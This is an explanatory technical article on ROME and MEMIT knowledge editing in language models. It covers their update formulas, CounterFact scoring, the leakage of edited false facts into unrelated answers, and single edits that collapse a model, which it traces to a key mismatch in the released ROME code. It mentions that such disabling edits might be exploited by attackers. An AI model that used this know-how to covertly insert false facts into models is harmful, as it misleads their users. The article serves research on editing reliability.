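# Specificity failures and model collapse after ROME and MEMIT edits

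## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact, and how side effects are measured

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model by altering some of its weights directly, without retraining it. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object, so a model that used to output Seattle as the Space Needle's location now outputs Paris. Practical uses would mostly involve correcting outdated facts, but experiments mostly insert false ones because a false answer is easier to trace to the edit.

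Two of the best-known methods for editing facts in language models come from overlapping teams at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one weight matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) then introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once into several matrices. Both methods can cause unintended damage. An edited fact may appear in unrelated answers, and a single edit may ruin a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how the harm from repeated edits accumulates. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not hold for larger systems.

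Researchers call the worst outcome "model collapse", in which an edited model loses its general ability, to the point of writing incoherent text and scoring no better than guessing on tests. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) sets the threshold at a perplexity of 1,000, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The term also refers to the decline of generative models trained on the output of earlier models, a kind of training that editing does not involve. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described that decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) surveys it.

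### The matrix that an edit changes

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and an MLP, or feed-forward layer, to each token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then the MLP, a small network of two matrices, processes each token separately. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands the token's 1,600 numbers to 6,400, a nonlinear function transforms them, and the second matrix, W, reduces them to 1,600.

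In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this arithmetic as a memory in which each hidden unit has a key that detects a pattern and a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 hidden units from a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments that activated each unit most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every unit, such as fragments ending in a range of times.

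ROME adapts the idea by treating the whole vector of 6,400 numbers that enters W as the key and the vector of 1,600 numbers that W returns as the value. Any matrix can serve as a store of keys and values, because one can solve for the matrix that maps a given list of keys to their values with the least squared error. ROME's derivation assumes that training has already made W the solution for some such list. Nobody can check this directly, since the list is unknown, but the assumption turns changing one fact into a problem with an exact solution.

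Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing. They garbled the subject's name with noise, then restored internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. The trace pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 18.

### A ROME edit, step by step

The edit begins with the key, k. ROME runs text ending in "Space Needle" through the model and reads the vector that enters W at the last token. That vector shifts with whatever words come before the name, so ROME puts short random prefixes in front and averages the results:

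k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject and the xⱼ are N prefixes that the model itself generates. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half 5 tokens long and half 10. Without averaging over prefixes, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell somewhat, from 89.2 to 86.1.

The next step is to find the value, v, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely completion when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for v by minimising the average of −log P(Paris) over the prefixed prompts. A second term penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps.

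Editing tends to make a new fact more probable than facts the model already knew. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured average probabilities of 0.92 to 0.99 for facts written with a batched version of ROME, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for facts the same three models knew before editing. They consider this overfitting one likely reason why models lose other abilities under repeated editing.

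Only in the last step does a weight change:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor v − Wk is the gap between the target value v and the value W currently returns for k. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much of that gap the update adds to the output for each incoming key. The denominator scales the update so that the added matrix times k equals v − Wk, which makes W′k exactly v. The added matrix has rank one, which gives ROME its name.

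C is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, meaning the average of kkᵀ over a large sample. It describes which directions these keys occupy. Meng and colleagues computed it in advance from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and used the same C for every edit to that layer. Among all matrices that send k to v, the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, in total squared error, though it still changes them.

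### Why other facts move

Suppose some other key q enters the edited matrix. Its output shifts by the same gap, v − Wk, multiplied by a single number:

p = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

Interference depends on how much the keys overlap, as a two-dimensional example shows. If C is the identity matrix I and k = (1, 0), then p is the first coordinate of q. A key at (0, 1) has p = 0, so the edit doesn't change its output. A key at (0.6, 0.8) has p = 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 of the full change, even if the key is unrelated to the edited subject.

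When C is not the identity, it moves side effects from directions that ordinary text uses often to directions it rarely uses. Suppose k = (1, 1) and C = diag(9, 1), so ordinary keys lie mostly along the first axis. The output for a key at (1, 0) then shifts by 0.1 of the change made at k, and the output for a key at (0, 1) shifts by 0.9. With the identity matrix, both would shift by 0.5.

Real keys also overlap. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the coefficient p and computed it for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models. The values cluster around zero, more tightly in larger models, but every layer of every model had pairs that clearly overlapped. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a coefficient above 0.95. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it reached 1.00. According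 to Hu and colleagues, an edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. ROME normally edits later layers, so this pair is an extreme case and doesn't show how often such side effects occur.

### How MEMIT differs

ROME insists that the new fact come out exactly right. MEMIT settles for a compromise. It looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises

λ · (average squared change on ordinary keys) + (total squared error on the new facts)

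and the solution again has a closed form:

Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of all the new facts side by side, so one calculation can write thousands of them. In the two-dimensional example, with λ = 1 and the single key (1, 0), MEMIT would move the target's output only halfway to its new value, and the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) would move by 0.3 of the full change. Meng and colleagues set the weight λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and found that higher values preserve old behaviour better but write the new facts less effectively.

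MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the change to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each change, since editing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

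The difference in objective hardly matters for single edits. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared the two methods on 1,000 facts, restricting MEMIT to one layer instead of spreading its edits over several. The scores were nearly identical on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but on Llama-2 7B, MEMIT's new facts carried over less well to rephrased prompts. They used r-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, because the original code does not match the published formula.

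### CounterFact and its scores

An editing method has to make the new fact hold under different wordings and leave everything else alone. The second requirement goes by the name of specificity, or locality. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test both. It has 21,919 records, each proposing one false statement as an edit. This is record 1067:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
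| Edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in": from Ankara (true) to Glasgow (false) |
| Paraphrase prompts (2) | "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" |
| Neighborhood prompts (10) | The same question, in varying words, about TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, the National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society, Gençlerbirliği S.K. and, twice, Agricultural Bank |
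| Generation prompts (10, with repeats) | Openings for free text about the university's surroundings, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

The neighbors are other organizations headquartered in Ankara, which the dataset's builders found by querying WikiData for subjects that share the true object. They chose closely related subjects because they expected their keys to lie near the edited subject's key. An older benchmark, zsRE, tests specificity on a randomly drawn fact, and Meng and colleagues found that this test detects damage poorly.

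Researchers mainly use three scores to evaluate edits. The Efficacy Score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edit's own prompt. The Paraphrase Score is the same share on the paraphrase prompts. The Neighborhood Score is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object, here Ankara, remains more probable than the newly written one, Glasgow. Papers often report the harmonic mean of the three as an overall score, along with a fluency measure that drops when generated text becomes repetitive.

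The table below gives results from the ROME and MEMIT papers, in percent. GPT-J has two unedited rows because the papers used different test sets.

| Model and edit | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited (ROME paper) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, one ROME edit at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
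| GPT-J, unedited (MEMIT paper) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The unedited rows are the baseline for the last column. GPT-2 XL already prefers the wrong object on about 22% of neighborhood prompts, so the effect of a ROME edit is the drop from 78.1 to 75.4. By this measure, single edits look almost harmless, while 10,000 MEMIT edits lower GPT-J's score by about ten points.

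### What the Neighborhood Score misses

The score compares the probabilities of two objects and ignores every other word in the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives Ankara a probability of 0.40 before the Gazi University edit and 0.02 afterwards, while Glasgow rises to 0.01 and the rest goes to nonsense. The prompt still counts as a success because Ankara is more likely than Glasgow. Even a broken model that ranked the two cities at random would pass about half the time. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) report in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that after a ROME edit relocated the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also boosted words outside the compared pair, such as "Vatican".

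Averaging also hides damage from individual edits. In the single-edit tests, each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model, and the GPT-2 XL result averages over 7,500 records. If one edit completely destroyed its copy, the average would fall by just over 0.01 percentage points.

The neighborhood prompts also don't test what happens when the edited subject is in the context. All ten in record 1067 concern other organisations, and none mentions Gazi University. The key that the edit targeted therefore never enters the matrix during the specificity test, and the edit affects the neighbors only to the extent that their own keys overlap with that key. In ordinary use, an edited subject often appears in the same passage as an unrelated question. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created this situation in CounterFact+ by placing the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt.

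## Edited facts that leak into unrelated answers

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that the Louvre edit also affected answers about other subjects. After the edit, mentioning the Louvre made GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such intrusions "loud facts". The edit also increased the model's highest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability), which suggests that it did more than swap one city for another.

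### Testing with the edited statement in the prompt

CounterFact+ tests for such leaks systematically. One record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test then puts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" directly before the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model should still rank French above English.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested single edits on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared constrained fine-tuning with ROME and, on the two larger models, with MEMIT. Constrained fine-tuning trains one layer on the new fact while limiting how far any weight can move. The table shows the Neighborhood Scores and two columns of differences calculated from them.

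| Model and edit | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unedited | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
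| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The added sentence would mislead even an unedited model, because it states a falsehood and puts the new object just before the question, and language models tend to favour recent words in their input. GPT-J loses 0.20 without any edit, so the edit accounts for only 0.26 of ROME's drop of 0.46. That is still more than half, and the proportion is about the same on GPT-2 XL. The subtraction assumes that the effects of the sentence and the edit simply add up, which may not be quite right.

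A second measure avoids the subtraction by comparing the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. The Neighborhood KL divergence is

NKL = Σ_w P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

where P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to w as the next token, P\*(w) is the edited model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the edit changes nothing, and it registers a boost to "Vatican" as well as one to "Rome". On GPT-J, adding the edited statement multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, the factors were 22, 31 and 1.3. MEMIT's factors are large partly because it starts from a very low value. With the statement added, its divergence on GPT-2 XL was slightly below that of fine-tuning, while ROME's was 3.5 times as high.

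Constrained fine-tuning leaks less, but the edited fact also carries over less well to paraphrased prompts. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* that, on GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning made the new object more probable than the old one on only 45% of paraphrased prompts, compared with 99% for ROME. Loosening the limit on weight changes improved the paraphrase score but increased the leakage. Fine-tuning with no limit reached 98% on paraphrases, but when the edited statement preceded an unrelated question, the correct answer was more probable than the new object only 5% of the time, compared with 33% after ROME. At least part of constrained fine-tuning's advantage therefore comes from making a weaker edit.

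Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw tentative signs of improvement with size, though their larger models also did better before editing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, ran the same kind of test on newer and larger models. ROME lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 64% to 52% and that of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX from 58% to 9%. MEMIT lowered their scores to 31% and 16%, respectively.

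### Overfitting to the new object

A CounterFact+ prompt contains both the edited subject and the new object, so the test cannot show which of them triggers the leak. Zhang and colleagues used questions that leave out the new object. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Answering takes two steps, or "hops", and "Steve Jobs" is not a sensible answer.

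Before editing, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 0.27% on such questions. This rose to 41% after a ROME edit and 26% after a MEMIT edit. The edits did help with the reasoning, since both methods raised the correct answer's probability from 5% to 18%, but they raised the new object's probability more. The correct answer was more probable than the new object on 94% of the questions before editing and on 35% after ROME. The questions come from CounterFactPlus, a dataset by Yao and colleagues that is different from CounterFact+.

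Zhang and colleagues use the term "editing overfit" for this effect, in which the model learns to produce the new object whenever part of the edited prompt appears. With ROME, the part that matters is the subject. GPT-J preferred the correct answer to the new object on 80% of questions that kept the subject but changed the relation, such as "When was Microsoft founded?", before editing and on 7% afterward. For questions that kept the relation but changed the subject, such as "Who is the founder of Amazon?", the share fell only from 84% to 80%. These questions are close to ordinary neighborhood prompts, which helps explain why the standard test misses so much.

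ROME's design makes this asymmetry likely. In a prompt such as "Microsoft was founded in", the model computes the key at the subject's last token before it has read the relation. The edited matrix therefore returns the new value whether the rest of the prompt concerns the founder or the date, and later layers have to suppress the new object when it is irrelevant. ROME's search for that value does little to encourage this, apart from penalizing changes in how the model completes "Microsoft is a".

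Leakage got worse when Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's search, presumably because the model learned to give the new object under even more wordings. Adding other, unchanged facts about the subject reduced leakage. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, instead added one fact about a neighboring subject. This reduced errors on neighbors by up to 6 percentage points in runs of 1,000 edits, though they used the ordinary test, which doesn't include the edited statement.

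Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Learn the Inference. An unedited model can often use a new fact correctly if the fact appears in its prompt. Their method runs the unedited model this way and trains the edit to match that model's internal representation of the subject and its output probabilities.

### Attention drift

Wang and colleagues investigated how the new object reaches the answer. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much it draws from each earlier token. ROME changes the subject's vector, which later heads use to calculate their weights, but leaves the heads' parameters unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that some heads then give more weight to the subject at the expense of the rest of the prompt, which they named "attention drift".

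They ran a ROME-edited GPT-J on prompts that began with the edited statement, then copied its attention outputs, six layers at a time, into the unedited model. This lowered the correct answer's probability by up to 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for the full edit. Much of the damage therefore comes through attention in the middle and upper layers, even though the edit changed an MLP matrix in layer 5.

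Across test prompts, the total change in attention weights correlated with the new object's probability at 0.49 when the edited statement came first and at 0.62 for other questions about the subject. Changes in attention to the subject's last token were more predictive than changes in attention to other tokens. The size of the edited vector was less predictive, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31 on the same two kinds of prompt. Attention drift explains only part of the leakage, since even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for less than 40% of the variation.

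Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the edited model. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the new object's probability fell by 54% on one type of prompt and by 90% on the other.

A further experiment with 100 ROME edits on a GPT-2 model suggests that drift and overfitting are two parts of one process. Wang and colleagues stopped the search for the new value from relying on changes in attention weights. About half the facts still reached a probability above 95%. For these facts, the score with the edited statement in front was 40%, compared with 16% under normal ROME and 56% before editing. For the other half, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 71%. ROME often seems to insert a fact by making attention heads fix on the subject, even when the edit would work without this.

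Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty pulls a head's attention weights back towards the originals, but only if the head attends to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The table compares this remedy with Learn the Inference for ROME edits to GPT-J. Each remedy has its own baseline because the two papers used different test sets. Paraphrase rows give the percentage of prompts on which the new object is more probable than the old one, and the other rows give the percentage on which the true object is more probable than the new one.

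| Remedy and test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the Inference: edited statement in front | 64.8 | 32.6 | 49.7 |
| Learn the Inference: other questions about the subject | 80.4 | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| Learn the Inference: paraphrases | 15.5 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| Attention restriction: edited statement in front | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Attention restriction: other questions about the subject | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
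| Attention restriction: paraphrases | 17.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 |

Both remedies recover more than half of the loss when the edited statement comes first, but less than a third on other questions about the subject. The paraphrase scores understate how much the remedies weaken the edit on paraphrased prompts. With the attention restriction, the new object's average probability on these prompts fell from 77% to 54%, but the score captures little of this drop because the new object is usually still more probable than the old one.

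### Preserving the other probabilities

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, tackled unwanted changes in fine-tuning, where the usual training objective has two relevant flaws. It keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new object even when that object is already very likely, and it doesn't control what happens to the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. KLOD, published in August 2026, replaces it with three terms:

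loss = L_target + 0.6 · L_other + 1.2 · L_prompt

L_target raises the new object's probability only until it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85. L_other removes the new object from the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and penalises their KL divergence from the original model. If Paris was three times as likely as Lyon before the edit, it should remain three times as likely afterwards, even though both are now much less likely. L_prompt penalises changes in the model's predictions within the prompt.

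Jeong and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into each model, so their results also include damage that builds up over many edits. Their locality score is the percentage of next-token predictions on unrelated prompts that match the unedited model's. This is stricter than the Neighborhood Score. But the prompts don't include the edited statement, so the results don't show whether KLOD would do well on CounterFact+. The table gives their ablation for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, in which they removed parts of the objective. Every version wrote more than 99% of the facts successfully.

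| Training objective | Accuracy on paraphrases (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Without L_prompt | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| Without L_other | 52.7 | 9.2 |
| L_target alone | 61.7 | 2.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning objective | 55.8 | 1.9 |

Limiting the new object's probability has almost no effect alone, so overconfidence cannot fully explain the damage in this setting. The limit matters more once training also protects the other tokens. Replacing the standard objective with L_target raised locality from 26.8% to 41.3% when L_other was in place and L_prompt was removed. Leaving the new object out of L_other also helps. When Jeong and colleagues included it, the penalty counteracted the edit and locality fell to 32.9%. L_other matters less on zsRE, where removing either preservation term lowered locality from 86.5% to about 82%.

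After editing with full KLOD on CounterFact, 55.3% of predictions on unrelated prompts differed from the original model's. The model switched to a token from the new object in 12.0% of all predictions on these prompts and to some other token in 43.2%, so checking only for the new object would miss most of the changes.

Users can raise the threshold to trade locality for generalisation (how well the new fact carries over to paraphrases). Raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 increased Llama 3's paraphrase accuracy from 47.4% to 62.4% but reduced locality from 44.8% to 19.5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD at the normal threshold beat standard fine-tuning on both paraphrases (68.1% against 55.2%) and locality (29.5% against 8.1%). KLOD still changed about 70% of that model's predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts.

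## How a single ROME edit can break a model

In early 2024, two research groups independently found that a single ROME edit sometimes left a model unable to produce coherent text, a far worse failure than leaking the edited fact into other answers. The main cause turned out to be a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its released code, although the problem first looked like a flaw in the method itself.

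### Replaying the edits that broke a model

The first evidence came from long runs of edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME to apply four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one edit after another. After anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, the model abruptly forgot nearly all its earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited to add new facts. The cause could have been damage accumulated over many edits, or the last edit alone.

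To test whether a single edit could cause the failure, the researchers took each edit at which a run had failed and applied it alone to a fresh copy of the model. The model broke again. The edited matrix had moved about 400 times as far from its original weights as it did after a normal edit (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ against 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, scaled by the size of the layer). The researchers named these "disabling edits", called them a fundamental limitation of ROME and warned that attackers might exploit them.

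MEMIT, writing one fact at a time, also broke GPT-J, after about 1,400 edits. Unlike with ROME, replaying the responsible edits on a fresh model did not make it collapse. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli conjectured that MEMIT was safer because it spreads each change over several layers.

### Searching CounterFact for disabling edits

Replaying failed runs finds only the disabling edits that occurred in those runs. For *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang and co-workers instead applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of the model. Running benchmarks on tens of thousands of edited models would have taken too long, so they used perplexity as a quicker warning sign. To test it, they edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from the original level to about 50,000. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every benchmark they tried.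 For the search, they calculated perplexity on only 50 sentences.

ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL on 77 of the 21,919 edits, GPT-J on 85 and Llama 2 7B on 21. That is less than 0.4% of the edits for each model, but the damage was severe, as the table of each model's worst case shows. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and PIQA consists of two-choice questions about everyday physics, so guessing scores 0.50.

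| Model | Perplexity before → after | LAMBADA accuracy | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.53 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 0.61 → 0.00 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.51 |

The usual specificity tests can miss even this damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 0.55, yet the model scored a perfect 1 for locality, measured here by whether its answers to a sample of unrelated questions stayed the same. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, left perplexity unchanged at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 0.71, but scored 0 for locality. A locality score based on a handful of questions can evidently miss a collapse or indicate one that hasn't happened.

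Yang and co-workers collected the three models' collapse cases, which overlap and total 107 distinct edits, in a dataset called HardCF. They applied these hard edits in sequence and compared them with a sequence of 107 normal edits. On Llama 2, the normal ROME edits left perplexity almost unchanged, at 37.5, and LAMBADA accuracy at 0.67. After the hard edits, perplexity exceeded 100 billion and accuracy was zero.

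MEMIT also collapsed Llama 2 on the hard sequence, with a final perplexity of about 68,500, compared with 100 after the normal sequence. So MEMIT can break a model when it edits these facts in sequence, even though the edits that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli replayed with MEMIT did not. GPT-2 XL did not collapse on the hard sequence under MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

In the hard edits for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". To build a larger test set, Yang and co-workers had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false statements that fit this pattern. ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL on 469 of them, or 34%, compared with 0.35% of CounterFact.

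### Two keys where there should be one

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in March 2024. Nothing in ROME's objective explained why some updates were so large, so they compared the code with the paper. The published formula uses one key throughout: k, the average over prompts with random prefixes. The released code used k in some places and k₀ in others, where k₀ is the key the subject produces in the bare prompt, with no prefix. With Δ for the matrix that ROME adds to W, the two versions are:

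published formula: Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

released code: Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The published denominator is a kind of squared length of k, so it is always positive and small only if k is small. The denominator in the code measures how much two different vectors overlap. If they barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update very large.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, the averaged key is k = (1, 0) and the bare key is k₀ = (0.01, 1). The code's denominator is then 0.01, so Δ moves the output for any key by 100 times the key's first coordinate, multiplied by the intended change v − Wk₀. For the bare key, the multiplier is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the edit succeeds exactly. For the averaged key, it is 100. For an unrelated key at (0.6, 0.8), it is 60, compared with 0.6 under the published formula. Most ordinary text contains tokens whose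 keys overlap somewhat with k, so an update this large disrupts the model on nearly all text.

The example also shows why efficacy scores were nearly perfect. In the vulnerable cases, CounterFact's main prompt begins with the subject, so the test feeds the matrix the bare key, the only key for which the code gives exactly the right output. In 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, the original code had an Efficacy Score of 99.9%, even though some edits had the abnormally large updates typical of disabling edits.

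In *The Fall of ROME* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues independently identified the same mismatch. They compared the fraction's numerator and denominator in the collapse cases with those in 1,000 normal edits.

| Average | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Denominator, normal cases | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Size of numerator, collapse cases | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |
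| Size of numerator, normal cases | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |

On GPT-J, the numerator is less than twice its normal size, while the denominator is about 300 times smaller than normal. Dividing the averages gives an update roughly 500 times larger than normal, close to the 400-fold difference in the replay test.

The formulas also suggest a simpler reason why MEMIT survived that test. MEMIT inverts λC + K₁K₁ᵀ instead of dividing by a number computed from two different keys, and the λC term keeps this matrix far from singular however unusual the subject's key is.

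### Why one-word subjects are vulnerable

The released code mixed the two keys in every edit. This is usually harmless because k and k₀ are similar, but in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J they differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

The first token has no earlier tokens to draw information from, and Yang and colleagues found that its key lies far from the keys of later tokens. In the prompt "Chicago is a twin city of", "Chicago" comes first, so its bare key k₀ is a first-token key. When ROME adds a prefix, "Chicago" is no longer first and gets an ordinary key, so the average k differs greatly from k₀. A subject with several tokens, such as "Space Needle", avoids the problem because ROME uses the key at the subject's last token, which always has a token before it.

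Two checks support this explanation. The first tokens of normal prompts had the same unusual keys, so the effect doesn't depend on the edited facts. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the problem prompts, the subjects' keys became normal.

They also found that first-token keys are almost identical to one another in GPT-2 XL. At the edited layer, these keys lay an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. An edit that targets the bare key of one opening word may therefore also affect other words when they open a text.

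It is less clear why first tokens are so unusual. In GPT-2 XL, part of the reason is the signal that encodes each token's position. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced the average perplexity after the problem edits from 19,878 to 1,398. The same change hardly helped GPT-J, where average perplexity stayed near 27,000.

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B avoid this kind of collapse because their tokenizers place a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, ROME collapsed all three models on edits that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

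Llama 2's 21 collapse cases follow a different pattern. Their subjects are mostly names that end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." The key mismatch contributes here too, since the denominators are tiny and using one key throughout prevents the collapse. But Yang and colleagues could not explain why these names produce such different keys with and without a prefix.

### What the corrected code repairs

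Gupta and colleagues released two consistent versions of ROME: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere, as the published formula requires, and p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. Yang and colleagues tested the same correction as r-ROME under the name C-ROME. When they used C-ROME for all the edits that had collapsed GPT-J, the highest perplexity was 51.8, compared with 49.0 for the unedited model. Results on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 were similar, so the correction prevents collapse from these single edits.

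Gupta and colleagues also compared the versions on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. They first made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then applied all of the edits in sequence.

| Setting and version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits, original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Single edits, r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Single edits, p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
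| 5,000 in sequence, original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| 5,000 in sequence, r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| 5,000 in sequence, p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

For single edits, the improvement in specificity may be smaller than the table suggests. The original ROME paper reported a Neighborhood Score of 78.9 on GPT-J, not 75.8. On GPT-2 XL, r-ROME raised the score only from 75.8 to 76.4.

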